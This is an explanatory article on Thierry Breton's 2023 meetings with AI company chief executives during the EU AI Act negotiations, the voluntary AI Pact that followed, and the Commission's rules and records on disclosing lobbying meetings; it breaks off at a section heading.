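# Thierry Breton's 2023 meetings with AI company leaders during the EU AI Act negotiations

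## Whom Breton met in 2023 and what was being negotiated

Thierry Breton, a French politician and former technology executive, was the European Commissioner for the Internal Market from 2019 to 2024. The European Commission is the EU's executive and drafts almost every EU law. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence, Breton met the heads of several technology companies with a large stake in it. Sundar Pichai of Google came to Brussels in May. In June Breton flew to California and met Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. He was also recruiting companies for an "AI Pact", a voluntary scheme in which they would apply parts of the Act before they were legally required to.

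Breton's meetings can be read favourably as an effort to win early compliance, or with hostility as giving large companies privileged access to a lawmaker. Which reading is more accurate depends partly on how much of the Act was still open to negotiation at the time of each meeting, and on who reported what was said.

The European Commission's official biography, *Thierry Breton*, lists his portfolio as industry, digital policy, defence, space, tourism, services and audiovisual media. He had been France's economy and finance minister from 2005 to 2007 and then chief executive of a large European technology company for ten years. His job in Brussels was to attract industry to Europe as well as to regulate it, and both tasks came up in California.

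Foo's Reuters report, *EU's Breton to discuss AI rules with OpenAI CEO in June*, describes Breton as the man who devised the AI rules. This simplifies his role, since the Commission adopts its proposals as a body, and by 2023 it could no longer change the text alone. In *Artificial intelligence*, a statement of 18 June 2023, Breton recalls working on the regulation from his arrival at the Commission and consulting businesses, governments, NGOs, trade unions and researchers before the proposal came out in April 2021.

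### Where the AI Act stood

After the Commission proposes a law of this kind, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, each adopt their own amended version. Negotiators from all three institutions then settle a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and Council must both approve the result. The Commission has no vote on that approval, but its officials take part in the trilogues and know the draft best. Breton described its role there as a "watchful eye".

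The Council agreed its version in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Pichai's visit on 24 May came three weeks before Parliament's vote, and the California meetings came nine days after it, as the trilogues were starting. The three institutions reached a political agreement in December 2023. Breton expected the law to apply from 2026.

The Commission's draft sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk. In Breton's summary, most applications carry no risk. The Act would ban a few, such as scoring citizens by their behaviour, and would require certification for others, such as software that reads X-rays. Programs that generate text or images would have to meet transparency duties.

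Foundation models fit this scheme badly. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks, so it has no single use to which a regulator could assign a risk level. The problem had looked minor in 2021. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Liboreiro wrote in *'We can't afford to wait'*, for Euronews, that its success shook up the debate in Brussels and brought these models under close scrutiny. In April 2023 members of Parliament added rules for the companies that build them, and SiliconANGLE (2023) noted that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, would fall under those rules. Another addition would make companies disclose the copyrighted material they had used in development, according to a Reuters report on Rappler.

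None of this was in the Commission's original draft. Google, Meta and OpenAI were all building such models, and the most important question for them in the summer of 2023 was how much of Parliament's addition would remain after the trilogues.

### Pichai and Google

Breton and Pichai had a history that predated the AI Act proposal. In late 2020, a Google strategy paper on the Commission's coming rules for online platforms leaked. *Google apologises to Thierry Breton over plan to target EU commissioner*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, describes a planned two-month campaign to remove "unreasonable constraints" on Google's business and "reset the narrative". One listed objective was to "increase pushback" on Breton personally to weaken support for the rules in Brussels.

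Pichai apologised to Breton in a video meeting. According to two people familiar with the conversation, he told Breton that nobody had shown him the document and that he had not sanctioned it. Breton replied that pushing back on a regulator and calling in the US government was "an old-century matter". Pichai promised to deal with him directly from then on. Google publicly described the talk as "frank, but open".

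The relationship was already adversarial when Pichai came to Brussels in 2023 for the face-to-face meeting he had promised. The Commission listed the meeting on its public agenda twelve days ahead. The Reuters notice, *Alphabet CEO to meet EU industry chief Breton, EU deputy chief* (2023), named Breton and Commission vice-president Vera Jourova as Pichai's hosts. It described the EU's new competition and content rules for platforms as background but did not mention the AI Act.

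The meeting took place on 24 May. Lisanne van Vucht, of the investigative outlet Follow the Money, later asked the Commission for documents about the meeting. Her request, *Google meeting 2023-05-24*, names as participants Maurits-Jan Prinz and Eleonora Ocello, two members of Breton's cabinet, his personal staff of political advisers. The files the Commission sent back include an internal report of the meeting.

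The public account at the time came from Breton. In a tweet that PYMNTS reproduced, he announced that he had "agreed" with Pichai to work with all major AI companies, European or not, on a voluntary AI Pact. According to the read-out that Liboreiro quotes, the two men agreed that "we cannot afford to wait" until the law applies. Breton also warned that compliance in Europe is "not pick-and-choose". According to ICT Business, he said he was pleased that Pichai recognised this and had committed to following all EU rules.

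Accounts differ on how far Google was involved in the pact. *Google asked to help with 'AI pact' by EU digital chief* (2023), a summary of Breton's official statement by the regulatory news service MLex, says that Breton asked Pichai to help form the pact, which falls short of an agreement. The Euronews headline had Brussels and Google pitching the pact together, although Google did not immediately reply to Euronews's request for comment and the details of the pact were still unclear. It is fair to say only that Breton asked Pichai for help and reported that Pichai agreed.

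After meeting Pichai, Breton defended the idea of an interim rulebook made of the "broad outlines" of the Act before a committee of the Parliament. He mentioned labels for AI systems as one measure that could come early, and said Europe had to manage the urgency without slowing innovation.

### Altman's threat to leave

On the same Wednesday, Altman was in London on a world tour to meet political leaders. He told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Time magazine first reported the remarks, and Malay Mail (2023) carried them in an AFP story. He added that there were "technical limits to what's possible". He told Reuters that the current draft was "over-regulating" but that "we have heard it's going to get pulled back", without saying who had told him.

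Breton replied on Thursday 25 May, tweeting that "there is no point in attempting blackmail" and denying that a clear legal framework was holding up generative AI in Europe. He also presented the voluntary pact as a way to help companies prepare. He told Reuters that the rules were there for the security and well-being of citizens and that "this cannot be bargained".

Taken literally, Breton's statement was wrong, since the rules were about to go through six months of bargaining. He meant that companies had no part in that bargaining. It was also a promise he could not keep alone, because the Parliament and the Council would decide the final foundation-model rules. Dragos Tudorache, one of the two members of Parliament leading its work on the Act, was better placed to contradict Altman. The Star's *OpenAI CEO's threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash* (2023) reports that he told Reuters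 he did not see "any dilution happening anytime soon" and invited Altman to put his concerns to the Parliament. Two sources in the same story said that Altman had cancelled a planned visit to Brussels. Other companies kept a softer tone. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, said he was optimistic that "reason will prevail" and that the final Act would be an acceptable compromise.

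Altman backed down on Friday, two days after making the threat. He tweeted about a "very productive week of conversations" in Europe and said OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to an AP report carried by Courthouse News. The threat had no visible effect on the Parliament, which kept its foundation-model rules when it voted on 14 June.

### San Francisco, 22 and 23 June

Four days after the retreat, EU officials told Foo that Breton would meet Altman in San Francisco the next month. The officials, who did not want to be named, described a "working session" on how to implement the Act in practice, including an in-depth discussion of datasets. Breton would also try to bring OpenAI into the AI Pact. In a statement on 18 June, he said that he would also meet Zuckerberg and that both meetings would be about the pact.

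The trip was also, and at times mainly, about the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal and harmful content online, which would start to bind the largest platforms on 25 August. On Thursday 22 June, Breton visited Twitter's headquarters to review the results of a voluntary "stress test" of the company's readiness with its owner, Elon Musk, and its new chief executive, Linda Yaccarino. According to *Europe just stress-tested Twitter and found it wanting*, an AP report (Chan, 2023), Breton concluded that Twitter was serious but that "work needs to continue". Because this meeting was about content moderation, it should not be counted as a meeting on the AI Act.

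Breton was scheduled to meet Zuckerberg, Altman and Huang on Friday 23 June. His planned press briefing was cancelled at the last minute, so the record of that day consists of tweets and short remarks to reporters.

Breton said that he and Mark Zuckerberg were "aligned" on the AI Act, according to a Bloomberg report that Gulf News ran in full as *Zuckerberg, Altman offer support for EU regulation of AI*. He said they agreed on its risk-based approach and on measures such as watermarking, which embeds a signal in AI-generated content so that people can trace it. The report gives only Breton's account and does not quote Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, spoke publicly for the company and was more careful, saying that Meta had expressed support for the objectives of the AI Pact but needed "to study the details".

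Much of the conversation was about other laws. Zuckerberg agreed to a content-moderation stress test in mid-July, and Breton said Meta had roughly 1,000 people working on the Digital Services Act. Breton also pressed him to spend more on fighting Russian disinformation in Eastern Europe, and raised a Wall Street Journal report on child predators on Instagram. The title of a Commission read-out confirms that the meeting took place on 23 June 2023. The Commission released the read-out in response to *Documents on meeting Zuckerberg/Breton in June*, a request by Fanta, another Follow the Money journalist.

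Sam Altman said that he appreciated the EU's foresight in taking AI so seriously, and told Breton that OpenAI looked forward to "running well in advance" and to offering a service that complied with European rules. A month earlier he had called the draft over-regulating. The two positions are compatible, because a company can praise the EU's general approach while hoping for fewer rules on its own products, and Altman's quoted remarks don't address the foundation-model rules. Datasets did not come up again either. Breton tweeted that the meeting was a "good discussion" and mentioned further talks, "notably on watermarking", with a hashtag for the pact. The Decoder's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman support EU AI Act* reproduces the tweet. Digital Watch's policy newsletter, *DW Weekly #117* (2023), headed its item on the meeting "Friends again".

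This meeting took place on Friday 23 June, local time, though some accounts give 24 June. The later date comes from Breton's tweet, which is stamped 24 June in The Decoder's copy because of the time difference. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg, Altman Offer Support for EU Regulation of AI* (2023) is timestamped 2:49 a.m. UTC on 24 June, which was 7:49 p.m. on 23 June in San Francisco and nearly 5 a.m. on 24 June in Brussels. Bloomberg already had Altman's remarks by then. TNW (2023), a technology news site, had also announced on 23 June that the meeting would take place "today".

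**Huang.** AP had listed this meeting as talks on the EU's Chips Act, a programme to expand chip manufacturing in Europe. Bloomberg reported afterwards that the two discussed artificial intelligence. Huang told reporters that Nvidia was "extremely likely" to invest in Europe, and Digital Watch quotes him as saying that Breton had encouraged him to invest "a great deal more" there. Nvidia sold the processors on which others trained their models, so the disputed rules affected it less directly than they did OpenAI or Meta. In this meeting Breton was seeking investment, as his industry portfolio required.

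Back in France on 26 June, Breton told the radio station France Inter that Twitter and Meta were "not dragging their feet" on the Digital Services Act.

### European companies

Breton also met European technology companies in 2023, though the evidence is weaker. *Meetings industry*, a request for Commission documents by Vranken, lists a meeting between Breton and the Swedish music-streaming company Spotify on 16 March. A similar request by Henning (2023) lists one with ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, on 18 September. Neither company's main business was building foundation models. The requests also list developers of such models, but as meeting Breton's staff rather than Breton himself. His cabinet met the London company Stability AI on 19 July, according to Henning, and OpenAI on 26 September. The entries for Spotify and ASML give only a name and date, so they do not establish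 that either company talked to Breton about the AI Act.

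## The AI Pact and Breton's case for voluntary early compliance

Breton argued for the AI Pact because he expected the AI Act to apply only from 2026, while people were already using ChatGPT and similar programs in 2023. In his June statement, he compared AI to the first cars, which people enjoyed for the freedom they gave until accidents led to road safety rules. He asked companies to start complying before the law required it because he did not want developers to pause or Europe to go three years without AI rules.

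Faster negotiations would have shortened the wait for the Act's rules but not ended it, because the Act included a grace period for companies to adapt. Liboreiro reported that the Act could take up to three years to apply in full. Breton still urged governments and Parliament, on the day he announced the pact, to finalise the Act before the end of the year, according to Foo.

His statement does not explain why the pact required meetings with chief executives, but there is a reasonable case for them. Breton could not order companies to follow a rule that was not yet law, so he had to persuade them. Few people below the chief executive can commit a company to spending money and engineers' time on complying with a foreign law years early, especially while its rivals spend theirs on the next model. Each company also had a reason to wait unless its competitors moved too, and a commissioner who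 spoke to all of them could tell each one where the others stood. The officials who briefed Foo before the Altman meeting wanted to discuss datasets in depth, and OpenAI knew far more about its datasets than the Commission did. According to Digital Watch, Breton also took the idea to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, soon after seeing Pichai.

This argument supports approaching chief executives more than it supports doing so in private. The Commission could have reached the same people through a published invitation on equal terms, and it issued one six months later.

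In its *AI Pact* invitation, the European Commission offered to publish companies' pledges, help them prepare staff and internal processes, and give front-runners a "first-mover advantage". Members could also expect to learn early how the Commission understood the Act, and to tell officials which duties looked expensive.

### What the pact meant in 2023

The pact had no text when Breton announced it, and descriptions of it changed within a month. He first described it as an interim rulebook with labels for AI systems. A week later, EU officials told Foo that members would apply the AI rules before they were enforced. By 18 June, Breton was describing a much more modest pact, in which a group of companies would "inform and raise awareness" of the principles behind the law.

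Nobody had said which duties companies would take on and by what date, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke its word. Breton could hardly have specified these terms, because he had also promised that the pact would match the final text of the Act, which negotiators did not agree on until December. This weakened the argument from urgency, since companies could not comply early with rules that did not yet exist. Very few details were available in June, when Meta's Nick Clegg said the company needed to study them.

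Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for competition and digital policy, was pursuing a separate voluntary agreement in the same weeks and gave the same reason as Breton. At a meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council in Sweden on 31 May, she said that the Act would take effect in two and a half to three years at best, which was "way too late" (The New Daily, 2023). She promised a draft code of conduct within weeks (The Star, *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks*, 2023).

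Breton's pact would prepare companies for one EU law. According to Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct*, Vestager's code would set basic international standards on matters such as risk audits and transparency, and the EU and the United States would jointly propose it to the G7. Breton was blunter on French television, where he said, in Digital Watch's translation, that the code was for countries that were "lagging behind", including the United States. At that point the code was a two-page briefing, and the council left it out of its joint statement. Within about a week, two commissioners had offered the same American companies two voluntary schemes, neither of which had a finished text.

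### Pledges and signatories

The Commission opened the pact to all organisations in November 2023 at the European AI Alliance Assembly, according to Access Partnership's *European Commission unveils AI Pact* (2023). Trilogues on the Act were still under way. Some 550 organisations expressed interest, and Kroet (2024) reported that the number had reached about 700 by August 2024. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, drafted the pledges and asked the organisations in the network for comments. The Commission says the final version reflects their input.

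In the text that the EU AI Office (2024) released in September, every signatory makes three core commitments:

- to adopt a strategy for governing its use of AI and working towards compliance;
- to map the systems it provides or uses in areas that the Act would treat as high-risk;
- to promote AI literacy among its staff.

Companies could add optional commitments, such as keeping logs, ensuring human oversight, marking AI-generated content, and telling workers about AI deployed in the workplace. They promised only "best efforts" and agreed to report on the results after twelve months. The pledges are not legally binding.

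A footnote largely excludes general-purpose AI models, the final Act's term for foundation models, from the pact. Separate codes of practice would cover most of the requirements on these models, and companies were not to include those requirements in their pledges. ChatGPT had made early action seem urgent, but the pledges left out most of the duties on the models behind it. Some accounts describe the pact as much stricter than it was. Bustamante (2024), in *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact*, writes that signatories would have to comply with copyright law in their training data and prohibit certain biometric systems, but the pledge text contains neither commitment.

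The first companies signed on 25 September 2024, sixteen months after Breton's announcement and almost two months after the Act entered into force. The European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) gives no exact number, but Stieffatre counted 115 in *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*. Breton had already left office, and Gao and Li called him the "former" commissioner in their report on the signing.

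As of July 2026, the Commission's list of signatories included two of the six companies below, whose heads Breton met in 2023.

| Company | Executive Breton met in 2023 | Signed the pledges? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Sundar Pichai | Yes |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Yes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | No |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | No |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | No |
| X, formerly Twitter | Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino (on content moderation) | No |

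Spotify and ASML are not on the list either. Meta told reporters in September 2024 that it was concentrating on complying with the Act itself and might join later, but nearly two years on it had not. Apple and the French developer Mistral also stayed out, while Microsoft and Amazon signed at the start. Bustamante reports that the Commission's spokesman Thomas Régnier, when asked about the absences, said that these were private companies "entitled to make their own decisions".

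This record offers little evidence that the meetings led companies to sign. Google and OpenAI might well have signed anyway, and Meta did not join, although Breton had said his meeting with Zuckerberg would be about the pact. Most of the other signatories are companies such as Porsche, Nokia and IKEA, along with many small software firms, and any company could join by writing to a Commission mailbox.

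### AI literacy: the pledge and the law

The literacy pledge shows how little signing could add. Signatories promised to promote AI literacy among their staff and others who handle AI systems on their behalf, taking into account those people's knowledge and training, the setting in which they use the systems, and the people the systems affect. Article 4 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, covered the same people and listed the same considerations in nearly the same words. It required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient" level of literacy. That standard was vague, but the pledge set none and required only an effort to promote literacy.

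The literacy duty applied from 2 February 2025, according to Patel's *AI Governance in 2025*. A company that signed on the first day had promised to act a little over four months early. The pledge covered only the period before the legal duty applied, so it lapsed on that date. A company that signed later was promising something the law already required. Signing did add the report after twelve months.

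The optional pledge on marking AI-generated content offered a much longer head start. Breton had raised watermarking with both Zuckerberg and Altman, and signatories could commit to designing generative systems so that people can detect their output as artificial. The Act requires this of providers from August 2026, with a few months' grace for systems already on the market, so a company that took up the pledge at the first signing was promising to act almost two years early. But OpenAI's statement on joining, carried by Euronews (2024), concerned the core commitments. In June 2026, OpenAI backed a separate Commission code of practice on marking, written to help implement the Act, in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026).

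### Whether the pact was self-regulation

In *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, dismissed the pact as an unenforceable commitment to self-regulate. The pact was plainly unenforceable. The group argues more broadly that technology companies wanted as few binding rules on foundation models as possible, and a voluntary scheme could have helped them. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of Parliament, told the group that members of Microsoft's ethics team had pressed her in March 2023 for voluntary commitments instead of mandatory ones. Two months later, before the trilogues began, Breton was promoting voluntary commitments in public.

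Breton's defenders can reply that the pact supplemented a binding law. Companies that regulate themselves normally write their own rules and decide how long to keep them, but here Parliament and Council wrote the rules, and each pledge was to end when the matching legal duty began. Eunews reported that the Commission answered doubts about the pact by saying companies were planning work they would have to do later anyway. Events mostly support this reply, since the Act passed and its duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. That does not settle whether the pact made the negotiators more lenient.

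If the pact was a supplement, its value depends on whether it led companies to act earlier. The main evidence is the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe*, published on 15 December 2025. By then the AI Office had received 105 reports from the more than 230 signatories. Companies that joined later had later deadlines, so those that had not reported had not necessarily broken their promise. The Commission said all signatories had "initiated internal processes" to meet the core commitments, and more than half had gone further, for example on human oversight and transparency about AI-generated content.

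These results are weaker than they sound, because a company can initiate a process without finishing it, and the claim about "all" signatories includes many that had not yet reported. The Commission had also said in September 2024 that more than half of signatories had made additional pledges, and had given much the same examples, so the later figure may count promises rather than actions. The reports showed strong progress on AI literacy, but literacy had by then been a legal duty for ten months, so the training may have owed as much to the law as to the pact. The companies reported all of this themselves, and the Commission's summary gives totals but no details of what Google, OpenAI or any other signatory did.

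An outside study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored sixteen companies on promises they had made to the US government under a scheme similar to the AI Pact. Scores ranged from 13.3% to 83.3% and were especially low for protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The study concludes that such commitments need clear definitions and public verification. The AI Pact's "best efforts" wording makes it hard to say what would count as a broken pledge, so the Commission's figures cannot rule out a similar spread among the Pact's signatories.

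### The pact in 2026

The pact is still running and has more than 3,200 members, but most have only joined a network for webinars and exchanges of good practice, which is also open to academics and civil servants. In July 2026 the Commission said more than 230 companies had signed pledges, the same figure it gave in December.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties on high-risk systems as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law. The resulting regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2027, and those on systems built into products, originally due in August 2027, will apply from August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI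 system rules*. The gap that Breton wanted to bridge has therefore grown by at least a year for the commitment to map high-risk systems.

Signatories gave the Commission feedback on the cost of complying, and the European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements* counts their contribution to the Omnibus proposal among the pact's successes. Breton had started the pact because he thought 2026 was too long to wait, but the Omnibus package postponed some of the Act's main duties beyond that year. The Commission does not say that signatories asked for the delay, and it had other sources of advice. Companies can keep signing until the Act applies in full, which will now be August 2028 at the earliest.

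## What the Commission's records disclose about the meetings

Most of what the public heard about these meetings in 2023 came from Breton's tweets and his remarks to reporters. The Commission's records provide a partial check on his account. The Commission publishes a register of meetings with lobbyists, and anyone can request the documents behind an entry under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's freedom of information law. Register entries appeared quickly but contained little detail about each meeting. The documents contain more, but the Commission released most of them months later, some with passages redacted.

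### The publication rules in 2023

The *Commission Decision of 25 November 2014*, still in force in 2023, required each commissioner to publish the meetings that they and their cabinet held with outside organisations or self-employed individuals about EU policy. A parallel decision put the same duty on directors-general, who head the Commission's departments. Officials below that rank had no such duty.

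An entry had to appear on the commissioner's website within two weeks of the meeting, with five pieces of information:

- the date;
- the location;
- the commissioner or cabinet members who took part;
- the organisation or self-employed individual they met;
- the subject.

The Commission left out the names of people representing an organisation unless they had "unambiguously given their consent". An entry for Pichai's visit could therefore read only "Google", as it would for a meeting with one of the company's Brussels lobbyists. Before the visit, however, Foo found Pichai's name in the Commission's agenda of upcoming appointments.

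The disclosure rules covered only a "bilateral encounter" arranged by one side to discuss policy. They excluded chance, private and social encounters, public events, and talks with governments. *Breton promotes European way of AI in California* (Table.Media, 2023) reports that Breton also met the state's lieutenant governor, Eleni Kounalakis, and opened an EU office in San Francisco during his California trip. Neither required an entry, but the talks with Zuckerberg and Altman did. The Commission could also withhold an entry to protect, for example, sensitive commercial information or an investigation.

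The press reports and document requests about Breton's meetings with Google, OpenAI and Meta do not include the exact register entries, so it is unclear what subjects his staff recorded. Van Vucht's request about the Google meeting comes closest, since she probably copied its date and list of participants from the register. Nobody appears to have filed a public request about Breton's own meeting with Altman in June.

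### Integrity Watch EU and the count of 955 meetings

The Commission's entries are easier to search on Integrity Watch EU, a website run by the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU. Every day the site collects the entries from the EU's open data portal and combines them with the Transparency Register, the EU's database of lobbying organisations, so users can see who met a company and what interests it has declared. Its *Commission Meetings* table goes back to November 2014 and lists the host, portfolio, subject and organisation for each meeting. The data depend on what officials declare, so any meeting that Breton's staff failed to enter would be missing from both the Commission's site and Integrity Watch EU.

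*Who has been lobbying the European Commission?* (Kergueno, 2022) used this data to rank commissioners and senior staff by the number of meetings they had held since the Commission's term began in 2019. Breton came first, with 955 of the group's 14,397 meetings. Anouk Faber, a cabinet member, was second with 502, and the next-highest commissioner, Nicolas Schmit, had 462. Breton took part in more than a quarter of the 3,474 meetings that involved commissioners.

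Breton was very open to outside organisations, but the count is weak evidence about AI. It covers every subject in a portfolio that ran from defence to tourism. It also dates from July 2022, before ChatGPT's release and ten months before Pichai's visit, so it includes none of the 2023 meetings.

The counting method may also have inflated the total. Integrity Watch EU counts each organisation at a meeting separately (Kergueno, 2025, *New data, more corporate access?*). If the 2022 analysis did the same, one meeting with five companies added five to Breton's total. Corporate Europe Observatory's figures on AI meetings in 2023 also come from published meeting data, but they cover senior officials across the Commission rather than Breton alone.

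### Three requests for the same Google documents

The Commission has 15 working days to answer a request for documents and can extend this by another 15. A requester who gets no answer, or an incomplete one, can file a confirmatory application, an internal appeal with the same time limits. Many journalists and campaigners file through AskTheEU, a website that publishes the correspondence and any files the Commission sends.

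Henning (2023), in *Documents related to 24.05.2023 meeting with Google*, asked on 16 June 2023 for all minutes, briefings and correspondence about Breton's meeting with Google. The answer was due on 7 July. On that day DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, extended the deadline to 28 July because it needed to consult others. On 28 July it apologised and said it would miss the new deadline too. It eventually released four documents:

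- a briefing for the meeting;
- a back-to-office report, the internal note that officials write after a meeting;
- an email from Google of 5 June;
- a letter of the same date, attached to that email.

Officials prepared for the meeting in writing and kept a record of it. Google followed up twelve days later, shortly before Parliament voted on its version of the Act. The back-to-office report is the document most likely to show whether Pichai agreed to help with the AI Pact or Breton only asked him to, but it would be the Commission's account of the conversation, not one agreed by both sides.

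Two other news organisations asked for the same papers. Politico's request, which Gennet (2023) filed as *Breton and Google* on 3 July, went first to DG GROW, the department for the internal market and industry. DG GROW passed it to DG CONNECT, which missed the deadline and sent six files after a reminder. Van Vucht asked on 26 November 2024. As before, DG CONNECT extended the deadline because it had to consult other departments, then missed the new date, 20 January 2025. After about two months, it sent her documents with the same titles as those it had already cleared for release to Henning.

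### The read-out of the Zuckerberg meeting

On 7 December 2023, as the negotiations on the Act were ending, Fanta asked for the documents on Breton's meeting with Zuckerberg. DG CONNECT extended its deadline to 30 January 2024 and this time met it. It released a partly redacted read-out of the meeting and a second file titled only "Document 2".

Fanta appealed on 29 January. According to his appeal, the Commission said it made the cuts to protect international relations, commercial interests and decisions still in progress. It said the passages removed to protect decisions in progress concerned law-making on the AI Act. It also cited the implementation of the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act (which sets competition rules for the largest platforms) and a code of practice on disinformation. This supports part of what Breton told reporters, since it indicates that the AI Act came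 up alongside the platform laws. It doesn't indicate whether he and Zuckerberg were "aligned" on the AI Act, as he claimed.

To withhold material about a pending decision, the Commission must show that disclosure would "seriously undermine" its decision-making. Fanta argued that it had not shown this. He cited the General Court's *De Capitani* judgment, which held that a fear of outside pressure justifies withholding material only if there is evidence that the pressure would substantially affect the decision.

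His argument is persuasive for the passages on the AI Act. Parliament and Council still had to adopt the text formally, but their negotiators had agreed on its substance in December. Releasing a summary of a conversation held seven months earlier seems unlikely to have seriously disrupted formal adoption. The Commission missed its first deadline for deciding the appeal and set a new one of 11 March 2024. The published correspondence ends without a decision.

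### The cabinet's meetings during the trilogues

Breton's cabinet continued to meet AI companies after his own round of talks with chief executives. Requests for documents cover at least three such meetings between July and October 2023, during the trilogues. *Documents related to two meetings 04. & 19.07* (Henning, 2023) concerns Stability AI, and *Documents related to several meetings 05.09* (Henning, 2023) concerns OpenAI. *2023-10-04 Google Meeting* (van Vucht), a request made more than a year later, concerns Google.

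| Company | Met the cabinet | Request filed | Extended deadline | What the Commission sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | 19 July 2023 | 1 September 2023 | 16 October 2023 | Ten files, late |
| OpenAI | 26 September 2023 | 13 October 2023 | 29 November 2023 | Seven files, late |
| Google | 4 October 2023 | 18 December 2024 | 11 February 2025 | A back-to-office report, a cover letter and a list of documents, late |

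The file counts for Stability AI and OpenAI overstate what the Commission released about them, because Henning's requests also covered other companies. The OpenAI request included ASML, the payments company Stripe and the investment firm General Catalyst. The files reached him after 29 November, when the trilogues had only days left.

The title of the Google report is more informative. Prinz and Ocello, the advisers who had attended Pichai's meeting in May, met Google "on the EU AI Act and the DSA" (the Digital Services Act). Breton's office was therefore discussing the Act with a company it would regulate while the Commission was taking part in negotiations on the final text. The title does not show what Google asked for or how the advisers responded.

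Some meetings may have left no written record. In *Google Meeting 2022-10-11*, Van Vucht asked about an earlier meeting between Google and Eszter Batta, another of Breton's advisers. DG CONNECT had no documents on it. Another department may have held some, but the 2014 decision did not require anyone to take minutes.

### The "San Francisco" report on OpenAI

The Commission was slowest to reply to Margarida da Silva. In *Exchanges with OpenAI*, she asked DG CONNECT on 4 May 2023 for its correspondence with the company and reports of their meetings. The department extended the deadline to 20 June because of the number of documents, then missed it. In August she pointed out that nearly 70 working days had passed, and officials told her the reply was "about to come". She appealed on 26 September. The Commission also missed the extended deadline for the appeal, and the files arrived some time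 after 10 November, more than six months after her request. By then Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, had long since published other OpenAI documents in TIME.

One of the files, a back-to-office report titled "BTO Meeting Open AI San Francisco", is probably not a record of Breton's meeting with Altman in San Francisco on 23 June. Its title gives no date, but Da Silva filed her request seven weeks before that meeting, and she asked about DG CONNECT's contacts, not Breton's. The dated meeting reports in the same release are from April 2022, June 2022 and March 2023. The title also mentions neither Breton nor his cabinet, although the Commission named them in the titles of the Zuckerberg read-out and the October report on Google.

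This evidence is not proof, because the Commission answered months after Breton's trip and could have included a report that did not exist when da Silva asked. But without a date or a list of participants, the San Francisco report should not count as a record of what Breton and Altman discussed.

### What the register left out, and the 2024 rules

Da Silva's files also show a gap in the rules on publishing meetings. One file concerns a meeting between OpenAI and "A2", apparently a unit inside DG CONNECT. Heads of unit and their staff do much of the detailed work on a law, so a company that wanted to change a particular definition might gain more from meeting them than from a photo opportunity with a commissioner. In 2023 they did not have to publish these meetings. According to Bion's *Von der Leyen II Commission adopts its internal working rules*, the duty to publish applied to only about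 400 people.

In December 2024, after Breton had left office, the Commission extended the requirement to disclose meetings with lobbyists to all managers down to heads of unit. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) also bars managers from meeting lobbyists who are not on the Transparency Register, as commissioners and their cabinets already were. Daniel Freund, a Green member of Parliament, said the change covered 1,100 more officials.

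A second decision, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024), replaced the 2014 rules for commissioners and cabinets. Commissioners and cabinet members must now take minutes of their meetings with lobbyists and publish them within two weeks. The minutes must include the main points raised, each side's positions and any conclusions. Managers have the same duty. The new definition of a meeting no longer includes the word "bilateral", so it also covers group sessions.

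If these rules had applied in 2023, the public could have read an official summary of Pichai's visit by 7 June, a week before Parliament voted. But the summary would not have had to name Pichai, because the Commission still does not publish the names of company representatives at meetings. The new rules also exempt meetings at which an organisation answers a "direct and specific" Commission request for information, data or expertise. A commissioner could try to claim that exemption for a meeting like the planned session with Altman on datasets.

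The extension greatly increased the number of published meetings. Kergueno counted 5,813 in roughly the first four months of the new Commission's term, against 2,183 over a similar period of the previous one. By late April 2026 the total had reached 27,523, more than in the whole of the 2019–2024 term, according to *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026). Lobbying may have grown, but much of the increase must come from meetings that officials would not have published before. The Commission has also stopped sorting meetings by portfolio, so those on a single subject such as AI are harder to find.

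Both decisions apply only from 1 January 2025. The Commission still has no duty to publish minutes of the 2023 meetings, and anyone who wants to know what Breton and the companies discussed has to request the documents.

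## The dispute over company access and influence on the Act

Breton's talks with chief executives were a small part of the contact between AI companies and the Commission in 2023. His critics object mainly to the wider pattern, arguing that companies met senior officials far more often than anyone else did and that this weakened the rules on foundation models. There is strong evidence of unequal access, but the evidence that it changed the law is more mixed and does not mainly implicate Breton.

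### Corporate Europe Observatory's count

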